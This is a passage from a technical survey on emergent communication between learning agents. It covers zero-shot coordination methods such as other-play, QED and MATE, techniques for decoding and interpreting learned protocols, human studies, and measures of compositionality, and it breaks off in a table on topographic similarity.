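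Other-play improved scores with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour and rank. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues relabelled them at random. Agents without other-play scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 with strangers. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its unfamiliar partner took this as "play your second card". With other-play, the score was 15.32 with strangers and 23.93 with the training partner. Adding a training task specific to Hanabi raised the score with strangers to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club played with the bots and averaged 15.75 with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot.

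The rules of Hanabi give hints a meaning, since a blue hint must point out the blue cards, and agents can still use that meaning when other-play scrambles their private conventions. The symbols in a referential game have no such meaning. Suppose the sender sends ba for the red square, and other-play relabels the messages at random before the receiver reads them. The receiver then sees each of the four messages with probability one quarter, whatever the object was, so it learns nothing from the message. The messages are interchangeable, like the 1-point levers, and none stands out like the 0.9 lever. Other-play is working correctly here, because strangers can't communicate with symbols that nothing distinguishes.

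When agents can't rely on free signals, they can sometimes give up some reward to use a channel whose meaning is fixed by the environment. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob for free with a light bulb, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet himself. Pairs trained by self-play use the bulb. When agents from different pairs played together, they scored +10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest, because some had learned that "on" means dog and others that it means cat. Off-belief learning instead trains an agent as though its partner's past moves came from a fixed reference policy, so the bulb can't acquire a private meaning. The resulting agents remove the barrier and score +5 with any partner.

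### Breaking the symmetry with costs and frequencies

Strangers can communicate with arbitrary signals only if they share some knowledge that distinguishes the signals and some that distinguishes the meanings. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) proposed distinguishing signals by the energy they take and meanings by their frequency. A robot that communicates by moving its limbs spends more energy on some movements than on others, and people and machines need to say some things more often than others. Agents should then use low-energy signals for common meanings.

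The four-object game shows how this picks out a code. Let the objects come up with frequencies 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, which follow Zipf's law (the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). Let the four messages cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If the commonest object gets the cheapest message and so on down the list, the average cost is

$$0.48 \cdot 1 + 0.24 \cdot 2 + 0.16 \cdot 3 + 0.12 \cdot 4 = 1.92.$$

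The reverse assignment has a cost of 3.08. All 24 codes communicate perfectly, but only one has the minimum cost of 1.92, so two strangers who both minimise cost will arrive at the same code.

Training doesn't find this code reliably. Swapping the messages for the two rarest objects raises the average cost only from 1.92 to 1.96, so there is little pressure to correct the mistake, but a stranger would misread both objects. The simplest test by Bullard and colleagues used five meanings with Zipf frequencies and ten messages, each with its own cost. Five pairs trained with the cost penalty and five without it, and both groups scored 0.97 with their own partners. When paired with strangers, agents trained with the penalty scored 0.58 and those trained without it scored 0.15, while always guessing the most common meaning would score 0.44. Scores varied widely between pairings, with a standard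 deviation of 0.22 for agents trained with the penalty.

The same researchers had less success when the messages were movements of a simulated arm with four joints. With ten meanings, no method let unfamiliar partners understand each other without practice. The researchers then froze the senders, trained a new observer on some of them, and tested it on the others. This is an easier test than cross-play because the observer has practice. Without further help, an observer that saw the full movements got 30% right, below the 34% it would get by always guessing the most common meaning. An observer that saw only how much energy each movement used got about 61%. The energy carried the shared code, but the observer that saw the full movements had trouble separating it from movement details that differed between senders.

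In their next study, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) dealt with messages that cost the same. They used five meanings and 17 messages, one of them cheapest and the other 16 in four groups of equal cost. Self-play pairs break the ties within a group arbitrarily, and they scored 0.95 with their own partners but 0.24 with strangers. Other-play solves this if the experimenter supplies the list of interchangeable messages. The new algorithm, QED, finds the list itself:

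1. It trains a set of pairs independently.
2. For every two pairs, it searches for the relabelling that turns one pair's strategies into the other's. If a relabelling fits closely enough, the algorithm adds it to a list of symmetries.
3. It trains new pairs with other-play using that list, and repeats the cycle until pairs do as well with strangers as with their own partners.

QED scored 0.93 both with training partners and with strangers, the same as other-play with the correct list. Bullard and colleagues then removed the two conditions in turn. The next table shows the average probability that the receiver gave to the right meaning when paired with a stranger.

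| | Equally frequent meanings | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Always guessing the commonest meaning | 0.20 | 0.44 |

When meanings are equally frequent, message costs alone don't help, because nothing determines which meaning should get the lower-cost message. Frequencies alone don't help either. When messages have no cost, the best strategy is to guess the most common meaning, which would score 0.44. The agents scored lower because they gave some probability to other meanings.

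This is the clearest demonstration that strangers can share a code that neither learned from the other, but it is small. The networks have one layer, the vocabulary has five meanings, and Bullard and colleagues call the game an abstract proxy for agents with bodies. The solution also depends on agents agreeing about which meanings are more common. If two meanings are equally common, strangers cannot tell which one gets the message that takes less effort. Groups of agents that live where different things are common will rank the meanings differently and misread each other.

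### What other-play leaves unsolved

Other-play can fail even when the symmetries are known. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. They score 1 in a round if their choices match and −1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Under other-play, both choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice in the second round or both switch levers, and either plan scores 0.5 on average. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they never match twice in a row, and their average score is −0.5. Some training runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch, so agents trained to coordinate with strangers still ended up with incompatible conventions.

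The tie depends on the number of levers. With ten, both players can repeat their choice, but switching leaves nine levers to choose from, so only repeating remains optimal. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that similar ties may explain the gap of about 8 points that other-play left in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues had every designer train several strategies with other-play, score each one with the same function, and keep the highest scorer. The function was a neural network with random weights, generated from an agreed seed. They proved that this method is optimal if designers can share a method but not the labels of the game, but then argued that it defeats the purpose, because designers who agree on an arbitrary scoring function have agreed on an arbitrary convention. In a referential game, they might as well agree on a codebook. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter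 definition, in which designers may share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

They also considered an older and stronger notion of symmetry from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which treats the choices in each round as separately interchangeable. It removes the tie, but it also stops strangers who play repeatedly from building on an early success to learn what each other's messages mean.

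### Recent work on coordinating with strangers

Ordinary training can produce agents that work better with unfamiliar partners than researchers had assumed. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that a strong bonus for random behaviour during training often leads to strategies that respect the game's symmetries and score much better in cross-play, although in some games this method can't find the best such strategy.

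Respecting symmetries doesn't help when the task requires agents to break one. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) built a game with this problem, in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. The agents can point at cards for seven steps, and then each chooses privately. Agents trained with self-play match perfectly with their own partners but only at chance level with strangers. Agents trained with other-play match at chance level with everyone, because they have unlearned "always take the green card" and learned nothing to replace it. The high-entropy recipe didn't raise matching between strangers above chance either.

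The new method, MATE, adds two things to other-play. Each agent sees a map of the image areas that its partner's network attended to one step earlier, and an extra training term rewards the agent for attending to the object that its partner will attend to next. The agents gradually settle on the same card. Over 48 runs, they matched in 87.2% of games with their own partners and 82.3% with strangers, where chance was 20%. The method fell to chance with strangers when the researchers removed other-play, the attention map, or the extra training term.

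The gains were smaller in a version of the cooking game Overcooked where only one agent knows the recipe. With unfamiliar partners, MATE scored 132 and other-play scored 117 (standard error 11). The agents' fields of view overlapped only part of the time, so they often had no shared attention to use.

MATE doesn't show that strangers can give meaning to arbitrary symbols. The training program translates the partner's attention map into the agent's own relabelled view, so a signal that means "this card" to one agent means the same card to the other. Pointing therefore has a built-in meaning, which a symbol like "ba" lacks. The card game is also less demanding than a referential game, because the agents can choose any of the five cards as long as they choose the same one, whereas a sender in a referential game has to convey one particular target. The method needs an object detector during training,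 and Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners.

Another approach gives the designers a language they already share. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had large language models write game strategies as computer programs and improve them using only self-play results. The programs achieved the best scores yet with unfamiliar partners in Yokai and a newer version of Overcooked. In Hanabi, the models were also given human players' conventions in ordinary language, and their programs outperformed other methods when paired with an existing bot. This is a realistic test because people often agree on conventions before a game of Hanabi, but it avoids the relabelling problem by starting with words that already have meanings.

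### Success without shared meaning

In the cases so far, two agents that succeed together have shared a code. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) showed that they may not when agents take turns as sender and receiver. Its two agents are in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or a green light and sends a signal, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Neither sees the other's room or knows which action goes with which light. They learn only whether the action was right.

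Suppose that red requires an open switch and green a closed one. Agent A sends X for red, and agent B has learned to open the switch when it gets X. When B is the sender, it uses X for green, and A has learned to close the switch when it gets X. Both directions work perfectly, even though X means red when A sends it and green when B does. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding. In 1,000 repetitions, pairs reached the maximum average reward of 1.00, but the receiver responded to the signal as the sender would have in only about half of the rounds. The receiver did so in every round in about 40% of the repetitions, and in no round in another 40%.

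The problem appeared when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80, on a scale from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right. Groups whose first two agents understood signals the same way recovered fully, while the others mostly didn't. In those other groups, if the newcomer sends X for red, B will understand it but A will misinterpret it.

Three agents that all play with each other from the start avoid the problem. Write $s_A$ for the code agent A sends and $r_A$ for the code it reads. With two agents, success requires $r_A = s_B$ and $r_B = s_A$, which leaves $s_A$ and $s_B$ free to differ. With three agents, A must understand both B and C, so $s_B = s_C$. By the same reasoning, all three agents send the same code, and each reads the code it sends. In the experiment, such trios reached a reward of 0.99, and receivers did what the sender would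 have done 98% of the time. When two of the three agents never met during training, the misunderstandings returned once those two began to interact, and the reward was 0.71.

The agents in this study are simple and keep a running tally of the rewards for each signal. They also share less context than most agents do, since the sender and receiver never see the same scene. But the underlying problem arises however the agents learn. In the usual referential game, one network only sends and the other only receives, so reward never depends on whether an agent could read its own messages.

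### When a private code does no harm

A team whose members will never change has little reason to learn a code that strangers could also use, and doing so may lower its score. In the lever game, self-play partners earn 1 point and other-play partners earn 0.9. Alice and Bob earn 10 with their private use of the light bulb and 5 if they remove the barrier. In the Overcooked test, agents from ordinary training scored 168 with their own partners, while MATE agents scored 143. The loss isn't always so large. Other-play barely lowered the Hanabi agents' scores with their own partners, and Bullard's pairs lost two points out of a hundred.

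Arbitrariness isn't a defect in itself. Paul Revere's lanterns were arbitrary, and so are most words in human languages. English speakers understand each other because they learned the same arbitrary code, whereas two pairs of agents trained in separate runs learned different ones. A team's private code can be perfectly regular and extend to every new object, so that only strangers can't read it. The co-adaptation that Rita and colleagues studied, by contrast, harms the team itself.

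The defence of private codes holds only while the team stays fixed. If an engineer retrains one of the two agents from scratch, the two no longer share a code, and a third agent that joins later shares a code with neither. A new agent can learn the code from recorded rounds. In the four-object game, examples of three messages are enough, because the remaining message must belong to the remaining object. In a larger game with a holistic code, the agent needs an example of nearly every message.

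## What it means for a protocol to be interpretable

A person might learn a team's code from recorded rounds, just as a new agent can, but that is only one sense in which a protocol can be interpretable. Researchers use the word for at least four claims:

- Signalling: the messages carry information about what the sender sees or is about to do.
- Listening: the receiver's behaviour depends on the messages.
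- Decoding: an analyst with records of messages and inputs can work out what the messages mean.
- Reading: a person can understand a message without studying any records.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. Suppose that, in the four-object game, the sender adds a third symbol for the object's size, but the receiver never learns to use it. The symbol then carries information that doesn't affect the receiver's choices. A receiver can also rely on messages that an analyst can't decode. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* describes agents that referred correctly to new combinations of attributes, but in ways so entangled that the paper calls them inscrutable. Even if an analyst could decode the message ba from a few recorded rounds, somebody seeing it for the first time could only guess what it means. Being able to read a message doesn't guarantee the other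 claims either, because an English message can be easy to understand and still misrepresent what an agent is doing.

### Messages that change nothing

In a plain referential game, a high score shows that the sender is signalling and the receiver is listening, because only the message can tell the receiver which candidate is the target. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that this no longer holds in richer environments, where agents can also move and act. An analyst there first has to check whether the agents use their messages at all.

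Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave the two claims formal definitions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message $m$ makes a difference to its behaviour:

$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert > 0.$$

Here $\pi(o, m)$ is the agent's behaviour after it observes $o$ and receives $m$, and $\mathbf{0}$ is an empty message. A receiver that reacts slightly to one message in a thousand passes this test, which *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls a relatively weak demand. Lowe and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree.

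Their experiment used a game in which each of two agents picks one of two actions, and a table gives the payoffs for every pair of choices. The program draws new payoffs each round, and both agents see all of them. One agent sends a symbol, the other answers with a symbol, and then both act at the same time. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

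$$\mathrm{SC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent and increases as one becomes a better predictor of the other. After training, speaker consistency was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and a plot of one agent's symbols against its actions showed that the symbols clearly indicated its next move.

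But the messages had almost no effect on play. Lowe and colleagues trained new agents in a version of the game that replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. These agents had a speaker consistency of 0.198, compared with 0.202 for agents that received the real messages, and their average reward was also nearly the same (1.42 versus 1.43). The researchers also tested every possible message on agents trained in the ordinary game. In 89% of test games with two actions, and 99.9% of those with eight, changing the message had practically no effect on what the other agent did.

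The correlation came from the design of the network, in which the same hidden layers fed both the action output and the message output. To choose well, these layers have to separate situations that call for different actions, so the message output will produce different symbols for different actions even if nothing trains it to. Speaker consistency was still 0.171 when the message output was untrained, but it fell to 0.028 when messages and actions had separate networks. The receiver also had little reason to use the messages, since a small network trained to predict the other agent's action did about as well from the payoffs alone as it did with the message added. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the same thing could happen wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, but they don't claim that it happens often.

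A measure can also miss listening. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. Payoffs change every round, so over many rounds the best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 and action 2 equally often. Message and reply are then uncorrelated across rounds, although the second agent relied on every message. Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the causal influence of communication, which holds one round fixed, substitutes every possible message, and measures how much the reply changes.

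Cutting off the messages after training is a less reliable way to check whether they are useful, because a neural network may fail on any unfamiliar input, including a blank message, even if the real messages contained no useful information. It is safer to compare the rewards of agents trained with a channel and agents trained without one.

### Building a dictionary from records

Decoding methods start from a list of messages, each with a description of what the sender saw. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, an algorithm that searches such lists for morphemes, the smallest stretches of a message that carry a meaning. CSAR stands for count, select, ablate (remove) and repeat.

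Suppose a sender uses a for red, b for blue, c for circle and d for square. Its messages are ac for the red circle, ad for the red square, bc for the blue circle and bd for the blue square. CSAR works through these four records as follows:

1. It lists every stretch of symbols, such as a, c and ac, and every set of meanings, such as red, circle, and red with circle. It counts how often each stretch and each meaning occur together.
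2. It gives each pair a weight and selects the pair with the highest. The weight is again mutual information, this time between the presence of a stretch $f$ and the presence of a meaning $m$:
$$I(F;M) = \sum_{x \in \{f, \neg f\}} \; \sum_{y \in \{m, \neg m\}} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$
The symbol a and the meaning red occur in the same two records, which gives 1 bit. The stretch ac and the meaning red with circle share a single record, which gives 0.81 bits. The symbol a and the meaning circle are independent, so their weight is 0. Four pairs tie at 1 bit, and fixed rules break the tie. Say that the algorithm selects a with red.
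3. It removes a and red from the records that contain both. The first two records now contain only c with circle and d with square.
4. It recalculates the weights and selects again. After three more rounds nothing is left, and the dictionary has four correct entries.

CSAR is greedy, meaning that it never revises a selection, so an early mistake can distort all later ones. Boldt and Mortensen considered methods that revisit earlier selections, but their first attempts took too long to run.

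Nobody knows the true morphemes of a learned protocol, so CSAR was tested on artificial languages generated from known morphemes. Some of these languages had synonyms, meaningless filler symbols, or a shuffled order. Each method received an F1 score, which combines the share of its entries that are correct with the share of true entries that it found. On exact matches, CSAR scored 0.79, and the best competitor, an alignment program from machine translation, scored 0.38. With partial credit, the scores were 0.90 and 0.73. Most of CSAR's errors were near misses, such as an entry with one symbol too many. Its accuracy fell most on small sets of records, morphemes that shared symbols, and non-compositional mappings.

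Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to five learned protocols, three of them from Mu and Goodman's games about coloured shapes. CSAR found 156 morphemes in the protocol for a game with only eight basic meanings, and 1,124 in the one for Mu and Goodman's reference game, which has five shapes and six colours. The average morpheme length ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 symbols across the protocols, so an analyst can't assume that each symbol is a word. All five protocols had more synonymy (several forms for one meaning) than ambiguity (several meanings for one form). Boldt and Mortensen expected this, because ambiguity lowers the reward but redundancy doesn't.

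Most morphemes stood for only one or two basic meanings, which has been interpreted as a sign of some compositionality. This interpretation calls for caution because the same symbol can appear in several entries. In the reference game, the first six entries in the list of strongest morphemes are all symbol 29, with the meanings ellipse, grey, green, rectangle, triangle and white. Each entry has a single basic meaning, but a person who received symbol 29 would learn very little from it.

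### Rules by position and one-to-one matching

CSAR looks for stretches of symbols anywhere in a message, while the algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) looks for symbols at particular positions. It groups messages by the value of one attribute, so that all messages about red objects form one group, for example, and finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. If several positions vary together, it records them as a combination. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, since these can't distinguish values.

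One of Vanderplaetse and colleagues' two datasets showed pairs of simple shapes in different arrangements, such as a filled circle to the right of a cross. In one set of agents, seven of the ten message positions always held the same symbol. The other three followed rules that depended mostly on whether the shapes were filled or empty. One pattern meant that both shapes were filled but different, without indicating which was which. The algorithm could find that rule only because the analysts had added "both filled" to the list of attributes. It found no rule for how the shapes were arranged, and the researchers concluded that the messages did not encode the arrangement. This is plausible, since the agents succeeded only 24% of the time. But the algorithm requires a symbol to be constant across a whole group, so it would also miss arrangements the sender expressed less regularly.

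Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, ask how well a protocol fits a simple word list. They count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, then find the one-to-one pairing $B$ of symbols and concepts with the highest total count. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_{(w,v) \in B} q_{wv}}{\sum_i \max(|m_i|, |l_i|)},$$

where $q_{wv}$ is the count for symbol $w$ and concept $v$, and $|m_i|$ and $|l_i|$ are the numbers of different symbols and concepts in record $i$. A perfect word list scores 1. The leftovers help to explain a low score: a symbol may serve several concepts, a symbol may have no concept of its own, or a concept may have no symbol.

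Their agents played a game with 50 concepts, where each message had to convey one of them. The best design used 50 symbols and scored 0.73. Another design used only 18 symbols and left 55% of the concepts without one, yet its agents still told targets from distractors with 86% accuracy. When messages had to combine up to four concepts, the better design's score fell to 0.23, while its accuracy was still 77%. An older measure, context independence, also rewards a one-to-one match between concepts and symbols. As *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) defines it, it is high only if each concept has its own symbol, used for no other concept.

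Working through the two original four-object codes by hand shows how much the answer depends on the method. In the holistic code, only colour has its own position.

| Method | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| CSAR | Four whole messages, one per object | Four whole messages, one per object |
| Rule detection | Rules for colour and shape | A rule for colour only |
| Concept-Best-Matching | 0.5 | 0.5 |

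Only rule detection distinguishes the two codes. CSAR and Concept-Best-Matching do badly on the code that reuses symbols because they ignore position, so a symbol that means red in one place and circle in another looks ambiguous. Both handle the version with separate symbols for colour and shape perfectly. Boldt and Mortensen note that CSAR could be extended to account for position, but this would require a much larger search.

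### Meanings that the analyst did not list

CSAR, rule detection and Concept-Best-Matching all need a list of candidate meanings, and they can match messages only to meanings on that list. Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on English photo captions, using the objects that people had labelled in each photograph as the candidate meanings. CSAR correctly paired "cat" with cat and "skier" with person and skis. But the labels included no good match for "bride", and CSAR paired it with dining table and tie, which are objects found at weddings.

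Something similar may have happened with a protocol learned in Mu and Goodman's concept game. CSAR's strongest entries pair symbol 32 on its own with circle, ellipse, rectangle and triangle, and with square combined with "and", but never with a colour. The symbol may mean that the concept involves a shape, with other symbols giving the details. If so, the dictionary has five conflicting entries instead of one correct entry because "involves a shape" wasn't on the list of candidate meanings.

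A missing feature can also produce a false translation. Suppose the pictures in the four-object game differ in where the object stands, and the sender's first symbol is *a* for left and *b* for right. If position is unrelated to colour and shape, an analyst who listed only those two features will find no pattern in the symbol and may dismiss it as noise. If nine in ten red objects stand on the left and nine in ten blue ones on the right, the analyst will conclude that *a* means red. That translation will fit 90% of the records but fail for every red object on the right. Real agents use such features. Messages gave the object's position in some of Lazaridou and colleagues' scenes, and the agents that could play the game with random noise probably relied on properties that no list of objects would include.

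Lowe and colleagues recommend intervening as a safeguard. Moving a red object from left to right without changing anything else would immediately expose the false dictionary entry. Intervening on the message is just as important, because a dictionary built from records describes the sender's habits and doesn't show whether the receiver interprets the symbols the same way. To test that, an analyst has to change a symbol and see whether the receiver's choice changes.

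Even a good list of rules may not help much with a holistic code. Vanderplaetse and colleagues' second dataset contained photographs of people, animals and round objects, with 96 attributes from human annotations. The agents found the target about 95% of the time, but the topographic similarity of their messages was close to zero. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked one combination of symbols, across all the positions that varied, to a single value such as *skateboarding*. An analyst can collect such rules one by one, but they don't help interpret a message that isn't in the records.

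### Grammar without meanings

Researchers can detect some structure without a list of meanings. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) applied methods that linguists use to infer the grammar of a human language from its sentences alone. One program groups the symbols of each message into a tree. Another then labels the branches, merging labels as long as this shortens the combined description of the grammar and the messages.

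The researchers trained agents on images of objects with three shapes, three colours and two sizes, varying the maximum message length and the number of symbols. Every pair of agents succeeded at least 95% of the time. The researchers then measured the share of unseen messages from the same protocol that each grammar could parse, and the share of random strings. A good grammar accepts the protocol's own messages and rejects random strings.

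| Maximum length | Symbols available | Unseen messages parsed (%) | Random strings parsed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 | 6, 13 or 27 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 78 |
| 10 | 13 | 98 | 3 |
| 10 | 27 | 96 | 1 |

For messages of up to five symbols, the grammars accepted everything, so the methods found no structure. For the longest messages, with vocabularies of 13 or 27 symbols, they found clear regularities, and the grammars were significantly shorter than those for shuffled versions of the same messages. But the structure was unlike that of human sentences. Almost every symbol formed its own class, and there was nothing like the distinction between nouns and verbs. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the symbols may be closer to letters than to words, which agrees with CSAR's finding that morphemes often span several symbols.

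Grammar induction depends on assumptions built into the programs that do it. The main tree-building program favors trees that lean to one side, as trees for human sentences tend to, and a second program produced differently shaped trees from the same messages. A grammar also only describes which strings belong to the protocol, so an analyst could use it to notice an unusual message but not to translate one.

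### People as receivers

Few studies have asked people to read or learn an emergent protocol, and they test quite different things. In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) had agents communicate through sketches, a medium people already know how to read. The sender drew each photograph with 20 straight black lines, and the receiver picked the photograph out of a set. When agents trained only to win the game, people couldn't decipher their sketches, even though the agents used them successfully. The sketches became easier to interpret when training also penalised differences between sketch and photograph, as measured by an image-recognition network. This reduced game success little or not at all.

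Symbols have no such resemblance, but their arrangement can help. Symbols are usually all equally far apart inside the network, so no two are marked as similar. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) let agents place each symbol at a point in a space, where related symbols could end up close together. The agents played with pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Confusing two animals or two vehicles still earned 0.75 of the reward, while confusing an animal with a vehicle earned nothing, so the agents had a reason to group the symbols.

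Tucker and colleagues then plotted ten learned symbols as points on a plane and labelled eight of them in English. They showed people one of the two unlabelled points and two pictures, one of an animal and one of a vehicle, and asked which picture the point referred to. Across five trained models, with about 300 answers for each, people chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plot based on a language model's representations of the English labels gave 66%, which wasn't significantly different. The result is real but modest, because participants were given most of the labels and only had to judge whether the new point lay nearer to the animals or the vehicles.

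In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), people learned the symbols' meanings by playing a game in which a parent searches a grid for a lost child, who can send one symbol to indicate its location. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an artificial agent in the other role. Of 106 recruits, 76 finished and passed an attention check. Half used arranged symbols, where nearby points on the screen stood for nearby places. The other half used arbitrary symbols, which had the same layout on the screen but randomly assigned meanings.

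Teams with arranged symbols needed 12.74 steps on average, and teams with arbitrary symbols needed 13.64. The difference came mainly from rounds in which the person was the child and had to choose the symbol (13.09 against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to interpret the symbol, the difference wasn't significant. People made decisions faster over the 20 rounds, but the researchers saw no direct improvement in team performance. There was no comparison group without messages, so the experiment can't show how much of the code people understood.

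In a second experiment by Karten and colleagues, participants drove a car through a junction without seeing the other cars. They didn't have to learn the code, because a program translated the other cars' messages into warning triangles on the screen. They got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when the agents sent messages at every step, and in 80.1% when the agents sent them about half the time. The researchers could translate the messages because they knew they were mostly about location and had records of where each car was when it sent one. The same symbol often stood for several places, so the triangles could only show where a car was likely to be.

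## What compositionality is and how it is measured

An analyst can translate a message piece by piece only if the code is compositional. Under the principle named after Frege, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains, the meanings of the parts and the way they fit together leave nothing open about the meaning of the whole. In symbols, let $\mu$ assign meanings to expressions, and let $\sigma$ be a way of joining the parts $m_1, \dots, m_n$. A language is compositional if every such $\sigma$ has a matching function $f$ for which

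$$\mu\big(\sigma(m_1, \dots, m_n)\big) = f\big(\mu(m_1), \dots, \mu(m_n)\big).$$

In the compositional code for the four-object game, $\sigma$ puts one symbol after another. For the message ab, $f$ combines the meanings "red" and "square" into the red square.

Frege never stated this principle explicitly. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence*, point out that he did state something close to the opposite, that one should ask what a word means only in the context of a sentence. They also argue that the term "compositionality" has changed meaning. Philosophers of language used it mainly to describe how a hearer works out a whole from its parts, while researchers on emergent languages use it to describe the form of the code.

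Compositionality is easily confused with systematicity, productivity and generalisation. A language is systematic if anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and productive if a few words and rules yield many different messages. Generalisation is how well particular agents perform on inputs they have not met. Bailey and colleagues found that some researchers define compositionality mainly as systematicity and others mainly as productivity. But a compositional language can be hardly productive. The compositional code for four objects, for example, needs four symbol meanings to name four things. Generalisation also depends on the agents, because a receiver may memorise whole messages even if their parts are perfectly regular.

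Human languages follow the principle only in part. Under the strict definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, a sentence's meaning can't depend directly on the conversation around it or the speaker's intentions. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi list idioms and irregular verbs as exceptions, and note that "red" means something different in "red apple" and "red brick". A protocol could therefore be more compositional than English, and so less like a human language.

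### A sender with parts, a receiver without

A sender's messages can have meaningful parts that the receiver doesn't understand. *Compositional understanding in signaling games* (Freeborn, 2025) shows this with a game about a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment, another signals the colour, and the receiver has to pick the right outfit. The receiver learns as if drawing balls from urns, with one urn for each pair of signals. After a success, it adds a ball for the outfit it chose to the urn it drew from, which makes that choice more likely the next time it gets the same pair.

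Once the players succeed every time, the two signals together carry two bits of information. The colour sender then replaces "red" with a new word, "rouge". A receiver that understood the parts would still know from "dress" that the professor is wearing a dress. This receiver learns nothing from "rouge" and "dress", because it has no experience with that pair. The new word appears in half of the rounds, so this receiver loses one bit on average, while one that understood the parts would lose only half a bit. In Freeborn's simulation, the loss was almost one bit.

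Freeborn built two receivers that can do better. The first has an urn for each word. After a success with "red" and "dress", it adds a ball to both urns. If it pooled the balls from the two urns, it would choose the red dress half the time and the blue dress and the red suit a quarter of the time each, so it applies a function that exaggerates the lead of the best option. It lost about half a bit when "rouge" appeared. The second receiver keeps records for both single words and pairs. It also lost about half a bit when it assumed that the new word was independent of the old ones, but almost a full bit when it started with a blank record for every pair containing "rouge".

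One objection is that these receivers have the answer built in. Freeborn replies that they are more general learners, which can also learn rules other than conjunction. The replacement test also shows only that the parts inform the receiver, not that they stand for colour or shape. Suppose the receiver with an urn for each word learns the holistic code from the four-object game, where an initial a means "red circle or blue square". If the second symbol becomes unreadable, the receiver can still narrow the target to those two objects, so it passes the test even though the code is not compositional.

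Neural receivers differ in the same way. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* examines two protocols that use three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes of 100 values each. Both pairs of agents were more than 99% accurate on unseen combinations. The researchers then kept one symbol of each message in place and shuffled the others between messages. In one protocol, the receiver got one attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. In the other protocol, the receiver got neither attribute right more than 8% of the time from any single symbol.

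### Topographic similarity

Most measures of compositionality ignore the receiver and score only the sender's list of objects and messages. The most common is topographic similarity. The linguists Brighton and Kirby proposed the idea in 2006, and Lazaridou's team brought it to neural agents. In a compositional language, changing one part of a message should change only part of its meaning, so similar objects should have similar messages. To test this, researchers calculate two distances for every pair of objects $x$ and $x'$. The meaning distance $d_X$ is often the number of attributes on which the objects differ. The message distance $d_M$ is usually the edit distance, which is the smallest number of symbols that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two:

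$$\mathrm{topsim} = \mathrm{corr}\Big(\mathrm{rank}\; d_X(x, x'),\; \mathrm{rank}\; d_M\big(s(x), s(x')\big)\Big).$$

For four objects there are six pairs. The next table gives their distances for the two original codes.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
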